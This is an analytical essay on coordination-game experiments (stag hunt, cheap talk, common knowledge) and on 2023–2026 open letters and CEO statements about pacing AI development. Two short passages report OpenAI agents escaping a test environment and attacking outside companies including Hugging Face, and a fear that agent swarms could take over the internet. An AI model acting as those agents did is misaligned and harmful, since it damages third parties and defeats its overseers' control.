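In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) let pairs of players say what they intended to do before choosing. In one game, each player got 1,000 points if both cooperated, and 800 from the safe choice whatever the other did. A player who cooperated alone got nothing, so cooperating was worthwhile only for a player who was at least 80% confident that the other would cooperate too. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pairs cooperated without messages, 53% did when one player could send a message, and 90% did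 when both could.

In that game, a player who chose the safe option had no reason to lie, because the other player's choice didn't affect her payoff. But a developer that races gains when its rival holds back. Charness describes an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton with payoffs closer to this case. The safe choice paid 900 if the other player cooperated and 700 if not, so even a player who meant to play safe had a reason to promise cooperation. When both players had promised to cooperate, they did so only 50% of the time. When the same researchers ran the game that Cooper and colleagues had used, the figure was 96%.

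This supports Aumann's objection that a promise conveys nothing if the speaker would have made it anyway. But cooperating was also slightly riskier in the second game, where it was worthwhile only if a player was at least 87.5% confident that the other would cooperate too. Messages still helped, raising the rate of cooperation from 19% to 42%.

Charness's own experiment in Barcelona found talk more helpful. It had 252 participants, almost all students of economics, business or the humanities. He paired them anonymously in each of ten rounds. In the sessions with messages, one member of each pair first marked on a slip of paper which of two choices she intended to make, and the other read it.

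He used three sets of payoffs for the stag hunt. In the first, both players got 90 points if both cooperated and 70 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 50 and the other player got 80. These numbers are the 4, 2, 0 and 3 of the original table, multiplied by ten and increased by 50, so the threshold is again two-thirds. Both players cooperated in 21% of cases without messages and in 84% with a message from one of them.

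The next table combines the three sets of payoffs in its first two rows. The last two rows each use one set.

| Condition | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises that matched the sender's choice | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

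Most participants in the prisoner's dilemma promised to cooperate and then did not, and hardly anyone who received a promise relied on it. A general preference for honesty therefore does not explain why the messages worked in the stag hunt. Promises were self-committing in that game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the third row, everyone knew that the sender had already made her choice before she wrote the message. This made promises much less reliable. Given the payoffs, a listener needed about 86% confidence to cooperate, but only 57% of the promises were true. Cooperation also varied widely among the six groups of participants. Two groups cooperated almost all the time, two soon stopped almost completely, and two were still mixed at the end. With so few groups, Charness could not rule out that messages written after the choice had no effect.

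The difference between Charness's results and those of Clark and colleagues is harder to interpret. Charness repeated their game in Barcelona with one sender instead of two, and both players cooperated in 84% of cases. He suggests that players may find it harder to work out what simultaneous messages mean, or that a handwritten promise may be more convincing than one on a screen. He also acknowledges that the two groups of students may have expected different things of their fellow players. That last possibility matters for AI companies because it would mean the same words can work in one industry or country and fail in another.

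### Messages in larger groups

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, added messages to the games that van Huyck and colleagues had used, and ran them with groups of nine. Before each of eight rounds, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 to indicate her planned effort. Everyone then saw how many players had sent each number, so the messages were public but anonymous.

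| Game | Groups in which most players chose the highest effort at the end, without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs depend on the lowest effort | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Payoffs depend on the median effort | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

In the game where earnings depend on the group's lowest effort, players earned an average of about $7.60 over the eight rounds with messages and $4.44 without, out of a possible $10.40. Only one group earned the full amount. In the others, at least one player chose an effort below 7 in some round, which reduced everyone's earnings even if most players chose 7.

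About 80% of players chose the highest effort, 7, in the first round, with or without messages. If nine people each have an 80% chance of choosing 7, all nine will do so only about 13% of the time, so in most groups at least one player starts lower. In three of the four silent groups, one player began with the lowest effort and the others soon reduced theirs too. Groups with messages could announce 7 again before the next round, and most of them stayed near 7.

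Blume and Ortmann found the full benefit of talk only when people played repeatedly, and they suggest that players used their messages as a kind of negotiation. This is a reason to expect more from regular public statements than from a single one. An open letter that nobody follows up would leave developers with no way to rebuild their confidence after the first sign that someone is racing.

Talk can also fail in a group. In one of the two groups that did not recover, effort fell to the lowest level, and in the other it settled around 4 and 5. Some players in these groups kept announcing 7 while choosing something lower. Once that happens, the others can learn very little from the announcements. Members of the less successful group earned an average of $3.90 each, less than in any of the silent groups, because they kept paying for effort that was wasted when others chose lower numbers.

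The game based on median effort is more forgiving, because one careless player out of nine leaves the median unchanged. AI is more like the game based on the lowest effort if a single reckless developer can cause a disaster for everyone, and more like the median game if the main danger is that most companies cut back on safety work to keep up with each other.

### The same news in private and in public

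Blume and Ortmann compared public messages with silence. They did not test whether the same messages would have worked if players had received them separately, and the case for open statements depends on the answer.

In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (2009), Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher compared three ways of passing on advice in a game where payoffs depend on the lowest effort in the group. After playing, the members of each group left written advice for the players who would replace them. In one version, each new player read only her own predecessor's advice. In a second, every player received all the advice on paper. In a third, the experimenter also read it aloud.

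Only reading the advice aloud reliably led groups to high effort. Players in the second version received the same words, but only players in the third could see the others receive them. Reading the advice aloud also gives it more emphasis, which may explain some of the effect.

Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, tested how private, shared and common knowledge affect coordination between pairs of participants. Each participant could work alone or attempt a riskier joint project that paid more if the partner attempted it too. Partners learned about the payoffs separately (private knowledge), from a messenger who informed both (shared knowledge), or from a loudspeaker broadcast (common knowledge). More people attempted the joint project after the broadcast than in either of the other conditions.

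The results fit the theory of the electronic mail game, in which private confirmations were never enough for players to coordinate. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes a similar set of studies in which participants imagined being one of two hunters. Participants were more likely to go for the large animal when a public smoke signal announced it than when the hunters exchanged a series of one-way messages.

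A public signal could have this effect without making anyone think about other people's beliefs. Corals, which have no beliefs, release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked people what witnesses to an event would know about each other. In one version of a story, Edward and his neighbor Sally see a car crash in each other's presence. In another, Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that Sally knows.

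When the two characters had seen the crash together, participants were 88% confident that they knew about it. Participants were 76% confident about beliefs with two further levels, such as what Edward thinks Sally thinks, and still 73% confident at six levels. Confidence was far lower when one character had learned about the crash without the other knowing. After the public event, 63% of participants also thought it would be justified to attribute beliefs of any depth to the characters, even ones too complicated to follow.

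People also made mistakes in both directions. When only Sally knew what Edward knew, 23% of participants still thought that beliefs of any depth were justified, and 13% denied this when the event was public. The first mistake is more worrying for AI companies. An executive who has told a few people in the industry that she would slow down may assume that her rivals know this and count on it, when they have heard nothing or only a rumor.

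These experiments show only that people act on public information about payoffs or on public advice. The information broadcast over the loudspeaker in Thomas and colleagues' experiment was true, and its source had no stake in the game. When a rival makes a public promise, it becomes common knowledge that the rival made it, but everyone can still doubt whether the rival means it.

### Pledges against a shared disaster

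In the games described so far, players who fail to coordinate earn a little less. AI developers worry about a disaster that would affect all of them, and some experiments on climate change include a shared loss of this kind.

Tavoni and colleagues published one such experiment in 2011, with 240 students in Germany. Each member of a group of six started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, each had a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. If everyone gave a fair share of €20, each kept €20 for certain. If nobody gave anything, each could expect to keep €20 on average, so the students had little to gain from reaching the target unless they disliked risk.

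In half of the groups, the players could twice announce how much they planned to give in the remaining rounds, but these pledges were not binding. The researchers also made the players unequal in half of the groups by fixing their contributions in the first three rounds, so that three players gave €4 per round and the other three gave nothing.

| Starting position | Groups that reached the target without pledges | With pledges |
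|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Pledges seem to have helped most where the players were unequal, although ten groups in each condition are too few to measure the size of the effect well. Successful groups tended to reduce the inequality over time, with the richer players showing early that they were willing to give more. The richer players are like a leading AI developer with more room to slow down than its rivals. If the comparison holds, a pledge by the leader to do more than its share could help more than identical pledges from everyone.

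All of these players knew exactly how much they had to raise. *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't know. Groups of ten first made pledges and then chose their contributions. When the players knew the threshold for disaster, most groups raised enough to avoid it. When they knew only that the threshold lay within a wide range, they gave much less than they had pledged, and disaster was almost certain. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference.

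A simplified example shows why the location of the threshold matters so much. Suppose ten developers would each lose 15 in a disaster, and each loses 1 for every unit of restraint it provides. If they know that preventing the disaster takes 100 units in total, each can pledge 10. A developer that then provides only 9 saves 1 but loses 15, so it keeps its pledge as long as it expects the others to keep theirs.

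Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units. One more unit of restraint lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the developer that provides it and 1.5 to all ten together. Each developer does better by not providing the extra unit, although all of them would gain if everyone provided more. The uncertainty has turned a game like the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, where Charness's participants kept only a tenth of their promises. In this example, providing an extra unit would be worthwhile for a developer only if the developers could narrow the range to 15 units or less.

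AI looks more like the uncertain case. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before its developer lost control of it, and developers might not notice that they had passed that point. Progress in safety research could also move the point. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies can coordinate their pace partly because they can all see the safety level at which danger begins.

The comparison with AI is not exact. The most advanced developer may create most of the danger itself, so its restraint would lower the risk by more than one contributor's does in a group of ten. Even so, a company that sincerely pledges to stop "before it becomes dangerous" will find at every step that one more small advance adds little risk. If rivals agree on a definite limit that they can all measure, and each will resume racing as soon as anyone passes it, then the advance that passes the limit is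 certain to do great harm by restarting the race. The limit doesn't have to match the true threshold to have this effect, but it must be below that threshold to prevent a disaster.

### A simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), online participants played a game designed to resemble the AI race. Each ran a company competing with one other company. In every round, both sides chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward one step. Unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately.

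From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or each won 50 if they were tied. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose all its points. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

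Two participants who always played safe would earn an average of 59 points each. If both always played unsafe, they would each earn about 61 when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60%, and 7 when it was 90%. So at the two higher levels, both would do far better if they both played safe. But a participant whose rival always played safe could win the whole prize with a single unsafe move, at a risk of roughly 10% or less in a race of average length. Restraint could therefore last only if each participant responded to the other's unsafe moves.

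Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also expected people who disliked risk in a separate gambling task to play more safely, but found no evidence of this.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, using exploratory analyses they chose after seeing the registered predictions fail. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round. Its coefficient was between 0.61 and 0.64 in the fullest versions of the analysis, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of an unsafe choice by almost 1.9. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 65%.

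The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had just played safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to play unsafe next. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also depended on what the participant had done in the previous round. People who began with an unsafe move tended to play unsafe later too, so some of the apparent reaction to the race may reflect initial differences between people.

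The data also cannot show that a rival's unsafe move caused the next unsafe move, because both players' choices depended on everything that had happened before. Still, we would expect this pattern if people watch their rivals more closely than they watch the danger. If AI companies behave the same way, a credible sign that a rival is slowing down may influence them more than another estimate of the risk.

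The experiment could not test that directly, since the participants saw each other's moves but could not send messages. Also, only the winner lost points in a setback, whereas an AI disaster would harm the rival and everyone else too. Adding a message stage and a shared disaster would make the game a much better test of public statements. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments and coordinated slowdowns next.

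In August 2026, they joined a larger team that repeated the race with AI language models in place of people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in races with two to five players. Models that chose the unsafe option about equally often could still respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to being behind, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models recalled the rules well but could not keep track of the state of the race. Relabeling the two choices could also change what a model did. These results are exploratory and apply to particular models and prompts, so they add little to what the human experiment shows about companies.

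### From students to companies and governments

The comparisons within these experiments are more likely than the percentages to carry over to the AI race. Charness's participants kept 94% of their promises in one game and 10% in another, although they came from the same university and used the same slips of paper. The difference came from the payoffs, and there is no obvious reason executives would respond less to payoffs than students do. But the experiment doesn't show that AI companies in a stag hunt would keep 94% of their promises.

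The participants in Barcelona earned about $10 each. An AI company could gain or lose many billions by breaking its word, so lying is more tempting, but the company also has more to lose if others find out. Charness's participants had no reputation to protect because they never learned who their partners were, while the leading AI companies know whom they are dealing with. Charness expects concern for reputation to make coordination easier outside the laboratory. In the AI race, that would depend on how quickly rivals could discover a breach. Players in the laboratory usually learned the result after every round, but a company might train a powerful system for months before anyone outside knew.

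A student in an experiment also makes her own choice moments after her promise. To keep a promise, a chief executive needs the support of her board, investors and staff, and a president needs officials and perhaps a legislature. Either may leave office before the promise comes due, so rivals have to judge the organization as well as the person who speaks for it.

The participants in most of these games had identical payoffs, and everyone knew what the payoffs were. Charness read the instructions aloud to make sure of this, as did Blume and Ortmann. An experimenter can thus make the game common knowledge before the players communicate, so that they have to worry only about each other's intentions. AI developers disagree about the danger, so they also have to wonder whether a rival sees the game as a stag hunt. Governments know even less about each other's aims, and for them this uncertainty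 is probably a greater obstacle to coordination than the size of the stakes.

Finally, the players in these experiments could usually talk from the first round, before anyone had disappointed anyone else, whereas AI companies would be trying to change course after years of racing. Van Huyck and colleagues also studied the game in which payoffs depend on the median effort, without messages, and every group ended up at the median it had happened to start with. Blume and Ortmann suggest that later work study the effect of talk after several silent rounds, which may be the most useful remaining experiment for understanding the AI race.

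## Open letters from AI researchers and company staff

Everyone who reads an open letter sees the same text and names, and can expect others in the field to have seen them too. An employee who signs beside a rival company's staff shows that she holds a view and knows they share it. Staff at Google and OpenAI used a letter for this purpose in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing both companies to allow military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. According to Awesome Capital's *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the signers argued that the pressure would work only if none of them knew where the others stood. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, so OpenAI's staff learned much more about opinion at Google than the reverse.

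A signature on an open letter does not show that anyone will act. An employee cannot commit her employer, and she gives up very little by signing unless she also promises to stop work herself.

### Four letters about the pace of AI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly.

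The institute's reasoning was close to the stag hunt. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it wrote that the labs would probably like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve it. But most signers did not work at those labs. The published list of prominent signers includes three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

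Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence of 22 words calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Each could now be sure that the other two had acknowledged the danger, and that they knew he had too.

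The signers learned much less about each other's plans, because the sentence does not mention speed. A chief executive could sign it without contradicting himself even if he thought that AI might kill everyone and that the best protection was for his own careful company to build it first. In the terms of RAND's model, the signers agreed that racing does serious shared harm. They did not say whether that harm outweighs the gain from racing while others hold back, which determines whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

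The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, makes the most demanding request: a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Fortune (2025) reported that the signers saw a threat to jobs, national security and civil liberties, and accused technology companies of going ahead without the public's consent. Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and the actor Stephen Fry signed, as did some eminent computer scientists, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. A developer could learn something about public opinion from the list of signers, but almost nothing about rival developers.

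In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

| Letter | Request | Signers at the leading AI companies | Response from those companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems above GPT-4 for six months | A few researchers | None announced a pause |
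| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The text required nothing specific |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | No chief executives | They kept developing more capable systems |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Help build tools for slowing down | More than 1,100 staff, including chief scientists and founders | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it at once |

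Company leaders signed the two letters that left their companies free to carry on as before. With only four letters, this could be a coincidence, and the technology had changed a great deal by 2026. But we would expect this pattern if leaders who fear the race are unwilling to call for a halt that might bind them before it binds their rivals.

### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

On the day it appeared, *Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other companies. Besides the chief executive and chief scientists already mentioned, they included several of Anthropic's other founders and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026) named two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as supporters.

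The total soon rose to 1,171, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 names on August 2. About 86% of those names were there on the first day, so the organizers had probably collected most of them before publishing any. In the earlier example of ten employees, the second-boldest person stayed silent because only one colleague had spoken. Publishing all the names together is a good way around this problem, since nobody has to be the first or second to speak in public.

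Some signers still wanted more protection. On the first day, 267 signers, almost a quarter of the total, were anonymous. The organizers had verified the signers' identities, according to Huxiu's Chinese report on the letter, *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Readers could therefore trust the total, but a worried researcher could not tell from the anonymous entries which of her colleagues agreed with her.

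The total also looks smaller relative to the size of the companies. Zvi reproduced a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. The result was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages do not measure support, because the LinkedIn figures include sales staff and recruiters, and some employees may not have heard of the letter. Zvi noted that the share was much higher among the best-known researchers, who probably have more influence over what a company builds.

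A signature is better evidence of conviction if it might annoy the signer's employer. OpenAI and Anthropic officially supported the letter, so their staff risked little. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and that Google did not immediately respond. Huxiu reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his opposition on the same day, arguing that talk of AI doom and centralized control was the greater danger. The 62 signers at Meta therefore probably meant what they signed, but their signatures are poor evidence of what Meta will do, since Zuckerberg disagrees with them.

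Zvi also noticed that the one developer missing was Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX. If a single developer that keeps racing can spoil pacing for everyone else, one absence can matter more than another hundred names from Anthropic.

### What the signers wrote about coordination

Seventy of the first-day signers added personal comments, and several described the coordination problem. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought that most industry leaders were uncomfortably worried about catastrophic risks, but that competition was causing all the labs to do only the minimum to address them. David Clyde of OpenAI doubted that the world could negotiate a slowdown fast enough but saw value in demonstrating broad agreement.

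Jeff Klingner, also at Google, came closest to the theory. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at labs in China and the United States see that all the others also think they need to slow down. Coordination would not be guaranteed, because racing would also remain an equilibrium.

The letter did not meet Klingner's condition, however, because almost everyone who signed worked for one of four American companies. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that the arms race with China was the much larger threat. Chinese developers could learn of the letter, because Huxiu reported on it the next morning. But Huxiu also reported that some academics and people in the industry suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules through regulation after losing ground. A Chinese developer who believed that would have no more reason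 than before to expect American restraint.

Some comments contain information that only insiders have. One anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people outside the labs often suspect that claims about capabilities are marketing, while people inside debate whether AI will advance beyond human control in two years or in four. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month and had significantly sped up the company's progress. Rivals might equally take this as evidence of danger or as a reason to hurry.

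### The trade-off between breadth and content

The comments also show that people with different views on slowing AI could sign the same request for tools. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that trying to pace AI could do more harm than good without proper care, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to avoid slowing down while its competitors advanced. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the effort but said it needed a much clearer account of what pacing meant.

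Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the 2023 pause letter, criticized the 2026 text almost clause by clause. He objected to its opening, which says that AI could help create a much better future but that this is not guaranteed. Engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, would not begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it might allow. He was harshest about the words "To realize AI's potential," which in his view treated AI as a good thing that needed only a little extra care. He also thought readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean that models sometimes break out of their test environments, while many signers would mean that future AI might wipe out humanity.

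Soares suggested saying instead that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Zvi also preferred that sentence and agreed that the published wording was deliberately ambiguous. But he thought the word "stop" would have lost many signers, and that the drafters could not have said more without losing support.

Rivals can learn more about employees' support for a joint slowdown from a letter asking for one than from a letter asking only for the tools to make it possible. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees would support a slowdown if rivals slowed too, another 500 only want the tools to exist, and 200 want neither. If people sign whatever they agree with, 800 sign the letter asking for tools and 300 sign the letter asking for a joint slowdown. A rival who picks a name at random from the shorter list can be certain that this person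 would support a joint slowdown. For a name from the longer list, the chance is only 37.5%, not much higher than the 30% for any employee.

But people do not sign everything they agree with. If most of the 300 would sign a demand for a slowdown only after 100 colleagues had done so, that letter might stop at 40 names, and rivals would conclude that support was 4% when it was really 30%. The vaguer letter would be safer for those 300 people because no one could tell them apart from the other 500 signers. Organizers could get some of the benefits of both letters by letting each signer endorse additional, stronger statements, with a separate count for each. In 2026, signers could do this informally through personal comments, but only about 6% wrote one.

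Vague wording also leads readers to different conclusions about what the signers said. Stan wrote that the letter was not a call to stop, while ABC7 New York's headline described employees as "calling for a slowdown." Common knowledge that 1,134 people signed therefore does not establish what they want. An executive who saw the headline and a rival who studied the text could form quite different expectations, and neither could be sure which version the other had in mind.

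### Why people signed the pause letter

A precise request does not solve this problem if people sign without agreeing to it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, wrote to 143 early signers of the pause letter, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe any signer had really expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line of the letter. Another computer scientist, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

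The signatories wanted to be part of a public warning. Many worried more about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs than about human extinction. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, hoped that the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. This aim is more modest than a pause and perhaps more realistic, since a manager who wants to delay a release can point to a thousand experts who share her concern.

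The study was a class project, and people who answered the email may differ from those who didn't, so it cannot show how common each motive was. It does show that a developer would have been wrong to assume that everyone who signed expected a pause, or even wanted one.

This is probably partly because the Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from a few experts and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signers saw it only when they were asked to sign. Organizers who negotiate the text with prospective signers should get wording closer to what those signers believe. But negotiation also lets the companies influence what the letter leaves out. By Altman's account, OpenAI helped word the 2026 letter.

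The number of people who signed the pause letter is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's copy gives 27,565 signatures on May 5, 2023, while Struckman and Kupiec put the total above 50,000 at about the same time. The institute acknowledged that some people had maliciously added false names after the letter leaked early. The identity checks in 2026 were an improvement, because rivals cannot infer anything from a signature that might be fake.

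### Whether an ignored letter makes things worse

An open letter calling for a pause could backfire because the failure to act on it is also public. The letter is supposed to weaken each company's expectation that its rivals will race. But if everyone sees a thousand experts ask for a pause and every company carry on, that expectation may grow stronger.

How much harm this does depends on what people expected beforehand. Suppose developer A thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival would pace if it trusted the others. Suppose also that a rival of this kind would have a 50% chance of responding to the letter with some public offer, while a determined racer would never respond. If A then hears nothing, its confidence falls to

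$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4} \approx 43\%$$

If even a willing rival had only a 5% chance of responding, silence would lower A's confidence from 60% to about 59%. The interviews suggest that the pause letter was closer to this case. Benjamin Kuipers, one of the signers, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust each other to join one. Anyone who shared that view learned very little when no pause followed.

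Signers who do the opposite of what they asked for may cause more lasting damage. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced xAI in July. People who remember this have a reason to discount the next letter, much as players in Blume and Ortmann's experiment could learn little from announcements after some group members had repeatedly broken theirs.

*Pacing the Frontier* can be ignored less visibly, because its request has no deadline and no obvious test of success. This protects it from a quick, public failure but makes it harder for the signers to hold the government to anything. It could also strengthen the expectation of racing, because it states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Readers learn that many insiders want the option of a slower race, but also that none of their employers is likely to go first. The second point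 is probably true and rivals already suspected it, but it still leaves a company that was waiting for someone else to move with little reason to stop waiting.

### Signs of influence on policy and opinion

The evidence that the pause letter changed the debate comes mostly from what happened soon afterward. Nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute reported intense media coverage. It also said that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, had used the letter to urge governments to act faster on its AI ethics principles. In the same week, a policy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. Except for UNESCO's use of the letter, these events might have happened anyway, and the institute had an interest in a favorable account. Reiner believed that the companies had slowed down but admitted that it was impossible to know.

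In 2026, the letter led at least one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, to raise his estimate of the chance that the world will handle AI wisely. Kokotajlo, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, said he did so largely because of that day's news. Zvi attributed such changes partly to the letter's likely effects and partly to learning that so many people would sign it. Schulman had hoped for the second effect, though Kokotajlo does not run an AI company.

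Readers of Zvi's post disagreed about whether the letter would affect policy. One argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board bring back Altman and threatening to leave. This reader expected a letter to the US government to have no more influence than physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that policymakers know they cannot judge the subject themselves, so credible public signals give them cover for a wider range of actions.

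Some legislators adopted similar language. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier" and urged the labs to agree on a joint framework immediately. They may have taken the phrase from the letter, but company leaders were also using it by then. The employees had asked the government to take the lead, but these legislators put that responsibility back on the companies.

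Public opinion seems to have changed little between Pew's poll in February and AP-NORC's in late September, but the pollsters did not ask identical questions, so a small change could have gone unnoticed. A large change would also have been hard to attribute to the letter, because OpenAI had disclosed only a week before the letter appeared that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and, as Axios reported, hacked at least two other companies.

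Polls of the public are a poor test of a letter whose main audience already worried about AI. A better test would have been to ask developers, before and after July 28, what they believed about their rivals' staff.

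## What happened when company leaders called for a slower pace in 2026

Less than seven weeks after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the leaders of several AI companies also said development should slow down. Rivals could learn more from these statements than from the employees' letter, because a chief executive can change how fast the company works.

### Nine hours on September 12

At 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12, Amodei published his 3,800-word essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An hour later, Elon Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Altman posted that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, by then the chairman of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. According to Berkowitz, the four biggest AI labs had set aside years of feuds in those nine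 hours to endorse a slower pace.

None of these posts gave a speed or a date. The firm commitments were about access for outsiders. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

| Leader | What he endorsed | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
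| Amodei, Anthropic | Slower progress, coordinated among companies and then governments | Access for outside evaluators |
| Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Amodei's essay | Nothing |
| Altman, OpenAI | Pacing the frontier | Access for outside evaluators |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's essay | Nothing |

The leaders also described pacing in a way that makes it hard to check. Amodei wrote that it meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm this, not halting training. Altman expected progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be," according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Outsiders cannot see how fast a company would otherwise have gone, so it could speed up every month and still truthfully say that it was pacing.

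How much rivals learned from each statement depends on how surprising it was. Altman's was not very surprising, because OpenAI had said days earlier that it would support international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop. Musk's was more surprising, since nobody from his AI company had signed the July letter. But a developer usually gains when its rivals slow down, so he had a reason to praise the essay whatever he planned to do himself. He also had a business tie to its author, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers. Hassabis spoke last, when agreeing was safest and silence might have looked like dissent.

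Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. He wrote that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. If they are right, no company is going faster than it thinks safe, so there is no coordination problem to solve. Otherwise the problem remains, and Meta, a well-funded developer, has publicly declined to slow down with the others.

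### Why the statements came in September

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. Similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

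He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. All of these claims are about payoffs. They imply that racing had become more dangerous and slowing down more useful, but not that rivals had become more likely to slow down.

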